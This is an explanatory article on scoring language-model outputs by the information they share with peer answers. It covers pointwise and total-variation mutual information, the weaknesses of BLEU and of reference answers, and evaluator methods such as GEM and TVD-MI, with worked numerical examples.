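# Judging AI outputs by shared information instead of human labels or reference answers

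## What does it mean to judge an output by the information it carries?

Some tasks have no answer key. When a referee reviews a new research paper, nobody has a list of correct remarks to check the review against, and the same is true of a written summary of what a particular student understands about programming. Language models, the AI systems that read and write text, now do a good deal of this work, and the people who build and use them need a way to tell good output from bad. One family of methods measures how much information an output shares with other outputs on the same task. Its mathematics comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, and much of its motivation comes from research on how to pay people for reports that nobody can verify.

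Suppose a review says that a paper's authors tested their method only on small datasets and didn't compare it with an obvious competitor. An editor could read the paper and the review and give the review four out of five. That grade is a human label, as is a preference between two reviews or a mark of right or wrong. Someone could also compare the review with a reference answer, which here is a review that an expert has already approved as good. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU (for translations) and ROUGE (for summaries) make this kind of comparison by counting the words and phrases that an output shares with the reference. But a paper submitted last week has no approved review to use as a reference.

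A referee's review can usually be compared with another referee's review of the same paper. The second review is a peer answer, meaning another response to the same task, of unknown quality. An evaluator can ask how much reading one review helps to predict the other. If both referees noticed that the paper omits a competitor, either review makes that part of the other easier to predict. A review that calls the paper "interesting and well written" barely helps, because the phrase fits thousands of papers. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) uses peer review as its main test case because such peer answers are available. It scores model-written reviews against human reviews that nobody had certified as good.

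The reasoning assumes that if two referees never spoke to each other and still agree more often than chance would produce, their agreement can only come from the paper itself. Information that two reviews share is then information about the source, the document or task to which both respond. It need not be about the paper's quality, since two referees who both favour famous universities will also agree more often than chance.

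### Work that graders cannot check

Human judgment is still the standard for text quality, but it is too slow and expensive to apply at scale, as Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*. A single academic study, Robertson and Koyejo's *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025), produced about 135,000 responses and needed some 4.35 million model calls to evaluate them.

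Expertise is the harder problem, since more money does not buy much of it. Robertson and Koyejo point out that the people overseeing an AI system often cannot verify what it writes about specialised subjects, and that the system may come to know things they do not. Someone who cannot follow a proof will mostly grade it on how convincing it looks.

The usual substitute is an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that an evaluator asks directly how good an output is, or which of two outputs is better. In a typical prompt, Robertson and Koyejo told OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, and name a winner or declare a tie. This is cheap and fast, but the model now needs the expertise that a human judge would have needed. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) tested LLM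 judges on reasoning about real medical cases, which physicians had marked step by step. The judges' specificity, the share of faulty reasoning that they correctly rejected, dropped to between 4% and 41%.

Robertson and Koyejo ask the same kind of model whether outputs share information about the same source, rather than which output is better. The hope is that a model can recognise when two reviews make the same point even if it can't tell whether the point is right.

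### The measures

Take a single uncertain quantity Y, say the verdict that a reviewer will give. If an outcome y has probability p(y), its surprise is −log p(y), which is zero for a certainty and large for a rarity. Entropy is the average surprise:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log p(y)$$

Information is measured in nats when using natural logarithms and in bits when using base-2 logarithms. A verdict that is equally likely to be "accept" or "reject" has an entropy of about 0.69 nats (the natural logarithm of 2), or exactly one bit.

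Mutual information is the amount by which this average surprise falls once one knows some other quantity X:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

H(Y | X) is the entropy left in Y once X is known. In the fraction, p(x,y) is how often x and y occur together, and p(x)p(y) is how often they would occur together if X and Y were independent. Mutual information is symmetric, so X carries as much information about Y as Y does about X, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

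Mutual information is an average over all possible pairs. For one particular pair, the corresponding quantity is pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x;y) = \log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y)$$

*PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) gives an example from a word-association experiment. When people see the word SHOVE, 94% of them reply PUSH, but PUSH makes up only about 0.05% of replies across all cue words, so the pointwise mutual information is 7.54 nats. The paper compares this with a pair of sentences about a boy walking through water and a boy walking on water, which 92% of annotators labelled a contradiction. The pointwise mutual information there is only 1.53 nats, because "contradiction" was one of three available labels and annotators used it about a fifth of the time overall. Pointwise values can be negative when seeing x makes y less likely, but their true average cannot be negative.

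Shannon's logarithm is one choice among many. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, worked with a whole family of measures that they call f-mutual information. Each member measures a kind of distance between how often pairs actually occur and how often they would occur under independence:

$$I_f(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y)\; f\!\left(\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right)$$

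The function f has to be convex, with f(1) = 0, so that independent quantities score zero. Setting f(t) = t log t gives back Shannon's measure. Setting f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives total variation mutual information, or TVD-MI:

$$I_{\mathrm{TV}}(X;Y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{x,y}\bigl|\,p(x,y) - p(x)\,p(y)\,\bigr|$$

Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. TVD-MI therefore lies between 0 and 1, while Shannon mutual information has no fixed upper limit.

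Papers differ on whether to include the factor of one half. Kong and Schoenebeck leave it out, which doubles every value. Robertson and Koyejo include it in their general definition but drop it when they describe their implementation. The 2026 framework by Xu and colleagues includes it, and the definition above follows theirs.

### Two reviewers

Suppose reviewers X and Y each accept or reject every paper in a large pile. Both accept the same 40% of the papers, and both reject another 40%. X alone accepts 10%, and Y alone accepts the remaining 10%. Each reviewer accepts half the pile, so if their verdicts were unrelated, each of the four combinations would cover 25% of the papers.

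| X's verdict | Y's verdict | Actual share | Share if unrelated | Difference | PMI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.15 | +0.47 |
| reject | reject | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.15 | +0.47 |
| accept | reject | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.92 |
| reject | accept | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.92 |

TVD-MI is half the sum of the four differences, ignoring their signs, which gives ½ × 0.60 = 0.30. This is also the difference between two probabilities that the verdicts match. The probability is 0.80 when both reviewers judge the same paper, and 0.50 when we pair X's verdict on one paper with Y's verdict on another paper drawn at random.

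Shannon's measure is the average of the last column, with each row weighted by its actual share, which gives 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19 nats. Learning X's verdict reduces the uncertainty about Y's verdict from 0.69 nats to 0.50.

Both numbers are hard to interpret without their maximums. If the two reviewers agreed on every paper, TVD-MI would be 0.50 and Shannon mutual information would be 0.69 nats. TVD-MI comes close to 1 only when there are many possible answers, as there are with texts.

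If a reviewer who accepts every paper replaces X, "accept, accept" occurs exactly as often as Y accepts, and "accept, reject" exactly as often as Y rejects. Independence predicts the same shares, so every difference is zero and so are both measures, whatever Y does. If Y accepts 90% of papers, the two reviewers will agree 90% of the time, more often than the original pair did. Simple agreement would therefore score the new reviewer higher than X, although both measures are still zero.

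A contrarian might form the same opinions as the original X but always report the opposite. This swaps the rows of the table, and TVD-MI is again 0.30. No information is lost, because anyone who knows about the habit can reverse the verdicts. The measures depend on whether verdicts vary together in a regular way, regardless of how they are labelled.

### From verdicts to texts

One can count verdicts, but hardly any review appears twice word for word, so counting is no use for whole texts. Language models offer a way round this because they assign a probability to any text. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text y gives the probability of the whole:

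$$p(y) = p(y_1)\times p(y_2\mid y_1)\times p(y_3\mid y_1,y_2)\times\cdots$$

Suppose a model gives the three words "The proof fails" probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.2 in turn (the numbers here are invented). Their product is 0.0001, which has a natural logarithm of −9.2. The product for a full review would be too small to handle comfortably, so people add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. If the prompt already contains another review that mentions a gap in the proof, the same three words might get probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, for a logarithm of −4.6. The difference, 4.6 nats, is an estimate of the pointwise mutual information between that review and these words. The estimate is only as accurate as the model's probabilities, and some methods avoid them by asking a model about pairs of texts instead.

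### Waterhouse's "Pay by the Bit"

The idea of valuing contributions in units of information predates current language models and was first applied to people. *Pay by the Bit* (Waterhouse, 2013) considers projects in which many contributors answer the same questions, each with one correct answer that nobody knows at the outset. Waterhouse thought it was a poor idea to pay people by the percentage of their answers that matched the project's eventual estimates. A person can often be right just by always giving the most common answer, and a careful contributor with a consistent bias can be very useful despite rarely being right.

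The proposal valued a judgment j by its pointwise mutual information with the correct answer a, which is log p(a | j) − log p(a). In Waterhouse's example, objects belong equally often to class 1 or class 2. A contributor always recognises class 1 but mistakes half of the class 2 objects for class 1. When this person says "class 2", the judgment is certain to be correct and is worth one bit. When the person says "class 1", the judgment has a 2/3 chance of being correct. It is worth 0.42 bits if correct and −0.58 bits if wrong. The average is about 0.31 bits per judgment, out of the one bit needed to answer each question.

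A wrong judgment can still carry information about the right answer. Waterhouse reanalysed medical records in which assessors had sorted 45 patients into four categories of fitness for anaesthesia. By the best estimate, one patient belonged in category 4, which was rare. An assessor who said 3 still scored 2.58 bits, because a 3 from that assessor made category 4 about six times as likely as before. An assessor who correctly said 4 scored 3.91 bits.

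The always-accepting reviewer has a real counterpart in Galaxy Zoo 2, where volunteers classify photographs of galaxies. Waterhouse scored 2,956 of its most active contributors. The best gave 1.68 bits of information per object, out of a possible 2.72. Another submitted 997 judgments, all "non-galaxy", and scored 0 bits.

Waterhouse acknowledged that the metric rewards consistency more than honesty and does not measure correctness. Like the contrarian above, a contributor who always swaps two classes loses nothing. The "correct" answers are themselves estimates, which a statistical procedure derives from the contributors' own judgments, and contributors who collude can mislead any such procedure. If the project settles answers by majority vote, the metric rewards conformity "and nothing else".

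Waterhouse also excluded subjective and creative work, such as summarising an article or rating other people's work. Researchers now apply the idea to those tasks. A review of a new paper has no single correct answer, so later methods use a peer's report instead. Kong and Schoenebeck proposed paying each person according to the mutual information between their report and a peer's, and proved that under certain conditions nobody can gain by distorting what they know.

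## What do human labels and reference answers contribute, and where do they fail?

Kong and Schoenebeck's payments depend only on how one person's report relates to another's. If two reviewers make the same mistake, it adds to the information their reviews share, and comparing the reviews won't expose it. A human label or reference answer can expose the mistake because it comes from outside the answers being compared. For example, an expert who knows a drug trial failed will mark down every summary that reports a success, however many agree.

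This outside check matters more when the answers come from language models, which may agree with one another for reasons that people don't share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared scores from LLM judges and people by treating each set of scores as a direction in space, so that a smaller angle means closer agreement. On the quality of the work, the judges' scores were 60.7° from a standard built on two human raters, and another human rater's scores were nearly as far from it, at 56.4°. On two criteria that were more subjective, the judges' scores were further from the human standard than another person's were, by 11.0° and 9.3°. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, and used another model to grade them. Its grades diverged substantially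 from those of the human assessors.

Evaluators have tried to reduce the number of true labels they need by using a few to estimate a model judge's bias, then using that estimate to correct a large number of its judgments. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that no such correction can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, which is usually the case when a laboratory tests its newest model.

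The outside check can also be a program. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests LLM judges on tool calls, the requests that a model sends to other software, and uses a fixed program to decide whether each call was right. This allowed 321,648 evaluations without a human grading each one, but no such program exists for deciding whether a book review is right.

### Counting shared words

BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, counts runs of one to four words. For each length n, p_n is the share of the output's runs that also occur in the reference. A repeated run counts only as often as it occurs there. As *BLEUBERI* (2025) sets out, BLEU combines the four shares and applies a penalty to short outputs. With the usual equal weights:

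$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\Bigl(\tfrac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Bigr),\qquad \mathrm{BP}=\min\bigl(1,\;e^{\,1-r/c}\bigr)$$

Here c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference.

Suppose the reference is "the new drug did not reduce the risk of stroke". One output drops the word "not", while another keeps the meaning but uses different words.

| Output | Single words | Pairs | Threes | Fours | BP | BLEU |
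|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the new drug did reduce the risk of stroke | 9/9 | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| strokes were just as common with the new medicine | 2/9 | 1/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0.89 | 0 |

The false sentence scores 0.67, and the true one scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Some versions of BLEU add a small amount to avoid exact zeros, but the false sentence would still score higher. The simplest form of ROUGE, a family of measures from 2004, instead counts how many of the reference's words appear in the output. The false sentence contains nine of the ten, and the true one contains two.

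BLEU can also score an unrelated question above a paraphrase in real data. *Polly Want a Cracker* (2019) uses BLEU to compare sentences with a question about hiring two private detectives to spy on each other. "What would happen if earth collided with a black hole?" scored between 0.20 and 0.25 because it opens with the same four words, while a question about getting two private investigators to follow each other scored between 0.15 and 0.20.

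These failures matter less when an evaluator averages over many outputs, since few will be near-copies with the meaning reversed. *BLEUBERI* measured how often BLEU picked the same chatbot answer as people did, using reference answers written by language models. BLEU's agreement rate was surprisingly close to that of the leading reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. BLEU and ROUGE therefore remain useful baselines for testing newer measures, including information-based ones.

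### Many good answers, one reference

Most sentences have several good translations, but a test set usually includes only one of them. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, showed that the choice of reference can change which translation system ranks first. Human translators tend to follow the word order and sentence structure of the original, a style called translationese. A system that translates into German in this style will match more of the reference than one that writes more natural German.

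Freitag and colleagues asked professional linguists to paraphrase the German references as much as possible without changing the meaning. They then scored three English-to-German systems against both the original and the paraphrased references. The first system had learned only from pairs of translated sentences. The other two had also learned from additional German text. One used it to rewrite its drafts into more natural German, and the other translated it back into English to make more training pairs.

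| | Sentence pairs only | With rewriting | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (0–100) | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, original reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

Scoring against the original reference put the system that people liked least first. Scoring against the paraphrases put all three in the right order, though by margins of only 0.2 points. Stronger evidence comes from 22 systems in a 2019 competition, where using paraphrases raised the rank correlation between BLEU and human ratings (Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical) from 0.72 to 0.79.

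The matching phrases help explain why. The winning system's most frequent four-token match with the original references was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times. Its matches with the paraphrases were rarer and carried more content, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

Choosing the most accurate reference didn't work in this study. Human raters gave the paraphrases a lower accuracy score than the originals (81.8 against 85.3), but the paraphrases ranked systems better. Adding a second ordinary translation didn't help either, probably because the translators shared the same habits. The two translations gave correlations of 0.72 and 0.76 separately and 0.75 together. *BLEUBERI* did find that extra references helped, but those were model-written answers to chatbot instructions.

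For long answers, some test designers now list what a good answer must contain, so that the wording matters less. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) built BigFinanceBench, a set of 928 open-ended financial research tasks. Each has a reference answer and a list of steps, worth points, that a grader can check separately. *ProfBench* takes a similar approach to professional work in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, with more than 7,000 expert judgments of whether a response met a criterion. An answer that takes a different route can earn credit if it reaches the same points, but it gets no credit for a good point that the experts left out.

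### References that are weak or wrong

Reference quality still affected translation metrics in 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual competition between metrics. Professional translators had written references for 14 of its 16 language pairs, and human graders scored these alongside the machine translations. The reference clearly won in five pairs and ranked near the middle in three others. For English to Chinese, it ranked between 11th and 13th of 19.

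Lavie and colleagues compared how well each metric ranked translation systems in two groups, one of which had weak references. BLEU's agreement with human graders was 0.15 lower in that group, while agreement for several LLM judges that used no reference was higher, by as much as 0.20. The groups contain different languages, which may account for part of the change, but the metrics that depend most on wording also lost the most agreement.

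The same competition included metrics that use a reference and metrics that don't. TASER, which uses OpenAI's o3 model, agreed better with human scores for individual passages when it had a reference (0.549) than when it didn't (0.499). Its two versions also differed in the two language pairs for which no reference existed (0.528 against 0.493), so the reference probably explains only part of the gain. In judging which translation system was better overall, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did as well without a reference (0.849) as TASER did with one (0.846). For individual passages, chrF, a simple metric that counts runs of letters shared with a reference, scored 0.554, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.489.

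Some reference answers are wrong. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a popular chatbot test. They found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of them. References written by experts can be wrong too. The Agentic Analyst's *finance ai benchmarks are misleading*, an audit by a former hedge fund analyst, reports problems in 12% of BigFinanceBench's public questions. In one, the fund's managers receive more in the reference calculation than the fund had earned. This is one person's audit, but such errors are easy to check.

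A correct reference answer can also lose its value once it is public. Developers train models on text from the web, which includes many tests and their answers, so a model may have trained on a test's answers before taking it. The model can then score well from memory, and its score no longer shows whether it can solve new problems of the same kind. New questions solve this only until their answers are published. Finance professionals wrote 160 original questions for Krumdick and colleagues, spending about an hour on each question and its answer. The set is now public, answers included, so later models may train on it.

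### Graders who disagree

A human label depends on who gives it. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tested this in 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If the conference had run the process again, about half of the accepted papers would have been different.

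Most papers are rejected, so two committees can easily agree on most decisions while disagreeing about which papers to accept. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) tabulates 166 papers from the first version of the experiment, in 2014. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they split on the other 43. Each committee therefore accepted 43 or 44 papers, and the other committee accepted only about half of those. Committees that accepted papers at random would have agreed on 23.5% of their acceptances, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

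The 2014 result can be compared with the earlier example of two reviewers by using mutual information. Knowing one committee's decision reduces the uncertainty about the other's from 0.58 nats to 0.53, so the mutual information is about 0.05 nats. TVD-MI is 0.13, compared with about 0.39 if the committees had agreed completely at this acceptance rate.

The 2021 figure may slightly overstate the disagreement. NeurIPS acknowledged that in 50 pairs, authors commented only on the copy with the higher average score, which could have pushed the two decisions further apart. Even so, the disagreement limits what these labels can prove about a metric. Any verdict on one of the 203 disputed papers contradicts one of the committees, so even a flawless judge would disagree with the committees on at least 11.5% of papers, averaged over the two.

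People disagree about whether an answer is correct, as well as about questions that are partly matters of taste, such as whether to accept a paper. Krumdick and colleagues collected three expert marks for each of 1,200 model responses. The graders had a reference answer and were told to fail any response with an error in it. They could choose "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". All three agreed on "correct" or "incorrect" for only 54% of the responses. The researchers left out another 14% because the graders reached no consensus or agreed that they weren't sure.

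When graders lack expertise, they may all make the same errors, which makes those errors harder to notice. *JudgeBench* (2024) warns that on difficult problems, people may favour an answer simply because it is longer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that an LLM judge trained on such labels picks up the graders' biases and inconsistencies.

### What a judge gains from a correct answer

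*No Free Labels* makes the strongest case for reference answers. Six models answered the 160 finance questions and 40 questions from MT-Bench, with corrected references, which produced 1,200 responses. Five of the models then acted as judges. GPT-4o did best of the five on the finance questions, answering 68% correctly, so the study could measure separately how well each model judged responses to questions it could answer and to questions it couldn't.

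In one test, a judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response. It had no reference, its own answer as a reference, or an expert's answer as a reference. Cohen's κ measured the judge's agreement with the human graders, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer | Expert's answer |
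|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | no | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | no | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without help, the judges were poor at grading answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. Giving them an expert's answer corrected most of this weakness. On such questions, the small Qwen model with an expert's answer did much better than GPT-4o without one. The judges were also too lenient with their own responses, most of all when they had no reference or used their own answer as one. These models are several generations old, and current ones would answer more of the questions, but they would presumably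 have the same problem with questions they can't answer.

GPT-4o could not solve these problems, yet it could identify which response matched a correct solution. Robertson and Koyejo's measures of shared information rely on a similar ability, but the peer answers they use may be wrong.

Krumdick and colleagues tested how incorrect reference answers affect judges. For questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, five judges marked single responses as correct or incorrect. Their average agreement with the experts was 0.69 with a human reference and 0.46 with none. It fell to 0.21 when people edited the references to introduce an error, well below the 0.50 with a reference answer to an unrelated question. The judges rejected correct responses for not matching the faulty reference, although they sometimes noticed the error and overruled it.

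AI judges overrule references much more often when they are confident of the facts. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct references for short factual questions with wrong ones. The judges still had to grade by the reference, and guessing would have scored 50%. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. The judges often rejected answers that matched the replacement reference.

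A judge that trusts its own knowledge over the reference shows good judgment when the reference is wrong, but it would also reject a correct reference about something that had changed since its training. Lee and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently better at following the reference. Their results suggest that newer models can be, since GPT-5 never lost more than 3 percentage points.

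Other recent studies report close agreement between people and judges that have a reference. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests memory over long tasks, a judge based on Qwen3-32B matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers from GPT-5.2. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports 97.5% agreement across 3,212 human annotations of a different judge's decisions. The human graders in *AMA-Bench* also had the reference answers, so their agreement with the judge shows that both compared answers with the reference in much the same way, but it could not reveal a mistake in the reference.

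Experts don't have to write every reference themselves. When Krumdick and colleagues used as references GPT-4o answers that human graders had marked correct, agreement was 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human-written references and 0.46 for no references. They recommend that evaluators at least have people verify their references.

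## How can a language model measure the information that two texts share?

Some estimators of shared information use the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words of a text. TVD-MI, as Robertson and Koyejo compute it, needs only a model's judgment of whether two texts respond to the same source.

### Perplexity, or the surprise in one text

The simplest measure of this kind uses a single text and no peer answer. Perplexity averages the surprise of the text's n tokens and then undoes the logarithm:

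$$\mathrm{PPL}(y)=\exp\Bigl(-\tfrac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p(y_k\mid y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})\Bigr)$$

In the earlier example, the words "The proof fails" had probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.2, which gives a perplexity of about 21.5. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing each word from 21 or 22 equally likely ones. Text with lower perplexity is more predictable to the model.

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared perplexity with LLM judges on eight datasets of human-graded text, from news summaries to solutions of reasoning problems, using models of the time such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3. On criteria that mostly concern the writing, perplexity had an average correlation of 0.51 with the human grades, against 0.44 for the judges. For readability, the correlation was 0.73 for perplexity and 0.34 for judges with a full scoring guide.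 The 0.51 average calls for some caution because it includes a perfect correlation of 1.00 for harmlessness, which is hard to believe unless very few examples were graded on it.

Perplexity did much worse where a grader has to check the content. For groundedness (whether a chat reply rests on the facts supplied to it), perplexity's correlation with human grades was between 0.01 and 0.11, depending on the model. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation as a judge was 0.32 to 0.37. On step-by-step reasoning, the average correlation was 0.16 for perplexity and 0.39 for judges with a full scoring guide.

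Predictable text need not be good. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports the perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, of several short passages written by language models. A passage full of repetition and one with very simple words and structure had the lowest perplexity. A well-formed passage that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest. A review that identifies an error nobody expected would also have high perplexity, while a falsehood that people often repeat would have low perplexity.

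A model can also have low perplexity on a sequence that it predicts wrongly. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved that if a Transformer, the design behind most language models, predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it predicts wrongly despite very low perplexity. They studied perplexity as a way to choose between models rather than to grade single outputs.

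Perplexity mostly measures how ordinary a text is. Comparing two probabilities for the same text removes much of the effect of unusual wording, because such wording lowers both.

### GEM

Xu and colleagues call their measure the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information (GEM). It compares the output under evaluation, called the candidate, with a peer answer.

If the two texts are reviews, GPT-4o first rewrites each as a list, with one judgment per line, beginning with "The reviewer appreciates", "criticizes", "questions" or "suggests". This way, the evaluator model gets no credit for predicting the peer's tone or layout. The instructions also tell GPT-4o to leave out the paper's topic, methods and findings, which can remove details that distinguish one complaint from another. For example, a complaint that the paper ignores a particular competitor might become "The reviewer criticizes the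 missing comparison", which could then match a complaint about a different competitor.

A second model, Llama 3.1, does the scoring. Its prompt casts it as the paper's second reviewer, shows it the candidate's list as the work of the first reviewer, and asks for its own judgments. The model doesn't get to write any. Instead, a program feeds it the peer's list token by token and records the probability that the model gave to each token. The program then repeats this with the words "Not Available" in place of the candidate's list. The score is the difference:

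$$\mathrm{GEM}(x,y)=\log p(\hat y\mid \hat x)-\log p(\hat y)$$

Here x is the candidate, y is the peer answer, and the hats mark the rewritten versions. This is the evaluator model's estimate of the pointwise mutual information between the two lists.

Suppose a peer's list has a log-probability of −200 on its own and −170 when the prompt includes the candidate's list. The score is −170 − (−200) = 30 nats, meaning the peer's list is about ten trillion times as probable with the candidate's list in the prompt. If the peer's list is 150 tokens long, the gain is only 0.2 nats per token, so a typical token becomes about 22% more probable. GEM doesn't divide by length, so a longer peer list allows a higher score.

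Averaging these pointwise values over many papers gives an estimate of mutual information. Xu and colleagues used 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference, with two human reviews of each paper as peer answers.

### Why GEM subtracts a baseline

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed an earlier method, the Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM), for paying people for written reports. It omits the subtraction, so its score is log p(y | x), which is −170 in the example.

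This is enough for payments. A reviewer can't change how probable the peer's review was to begin with, so subtracting that amount wouldn't change which report pays the most. Subtracting it also wouldn't change the ranking of several models if they all face the same peer answers, since every model's average would change by the same amount.

The baseline matters when we compare scores across tasks. Suppose the peer review of another paper is short, with a log-probability of −60 on its own and −58 given the candidate. GPPM gives this candidate −58 and the earlier one −170, although this candidate barely helped to predict the peer's review. GEM gives this candidate 2 nats and the earlier one 30. As Xu and colleagues present it, GEM predicts one report from another in the same way as GPPM but measures how much the prediction improves.

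### GEM-S and the credit for an obvious topic

Two reviews of the same paper may resemble each other simply because anyone who had read the abstract would make certain remarks. GEM-S deals with this by including a synopsis of the task, θ, in both prompts:

$$\text{GEM-S}(x,y)=\log p(\hat y\mid \hat x,\theta)-\log p(\hat y\mid\theta)$$

In the running example, suppose the abstract alone raises the log-probability of the peer's list from −200 to −180, and adding the candidate raises it to −168. The candidate's GEM-S score is then 12 nats. A candidate that only restated the abstract would leave the log-probability at −180 and score zero, although it might have scored up to 20 nats under plain GEM.

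Xu and colleagues also tried a longer synopsis, which added to the abstract a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the paper's authors mention themselves, so that a review would earn credit only for its own criticism. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models they tested, averaged 25.8 nats under GEM and 11.5 with the abstract in the prompt. With the longer synopsis it averaged 5.9, so more than three quarters of its original score came from material the paper supplied. For restaurant reviews, the synopsis was only the restaurant's category, which removes much less.

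### How far to trust the nats

These figures come from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). With the 8-billion-parameter version, Claude 3 Opus averaged 60.9 nats under GEM instead of 25.8, and GPT-4o averaged 48.0 instead of 20.1. The two versions ranked the tested models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93). GEM scores are therefore useful for comparing outputs, but only when the same evaluator model has scored them all.

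The formula helps explain the difference. On average, an inaccurate model gives real texts lower log-probabilities than a perfectly accurate one would. This lowers the score through GEM's first term but raises it through the second, which is subtracted, so GEM can come out too high or too low. The smaller Llama was probably much worse at predicting a review without another text as context, which would inflate every score it produced.

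Errors in the other direction also occur. With the longest synopsis, Google's Gemini Pro averaged −0.26 nats, though true mutual information can't be negative.

True mutual information is also symmetric, but a language model's estimates may not be. Xu and colleagues computed the joint probability of 5,328 pairs of reviews in both orders and found a rank correlation of 0.94. This is weaker evidence of symmetry than it looks, because joint probability depends heavily on the total length of the two reviews, which is the same in both orders. Suppose two reviews each have a log-probability of −200 alone. Joint log-probabilities of −370 in one order and −385 in the other are close, but they imply 30 nats of shared information in the first order and 15 in the second.

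### TVD-MI: real pairs and shuffled pairs

Robertson and Koyejo's method uses a recognition test instead of word prediction. It needs real pairs, which are two responses to the same source, and shuffled pairs, which are responses to different sources, such as reviews of two different papers. The evaluator model, GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments, reads both texts without being told which kind of pair they form. Robertson and Koyejo prompt it to judge whether the texts show evidence of coming from the same source, and suggest looking for specific details that both contain and for overlap that would be unlikely if the sources were different. The model may reason before it answers, but only the final label counts.

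The score combines the share of real pairs that the model recognises (the true positive rate, TPR) with the share of shuffled pairs that it recognises (the true negative rate, TNR):

$$\hat I_{\mathrm{TV}}=\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{TNR}-1$$

Suppose the model correctly identifies 90% of real pairs and 85% of shuffled pairs. Its score is 0.90 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.75. Subtracting one removes the credit for guessing. A model that always answers "same source" gets every real pair right and every shuffled pair wrong, so it scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A model that answers by coin toss scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 on average.

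The result is a lower bound on the true TVD-MI, which is the largest difference in probability that any event can have between real and shuffled pairs. The answer "same source" is one such event, with a probability of 0.90 for real pairs and 0.15 for shuffled pairs, so the true TVD-MI is at least 0.75. A better evaluator model might give a higher estimate. The estimate equals the true value if the model answers "same source" for exactly those pairs that are more likely to occur as real pairs than as shuffled ones. The bound assumes that the model's true rates are known, and a small sample can overstate them.

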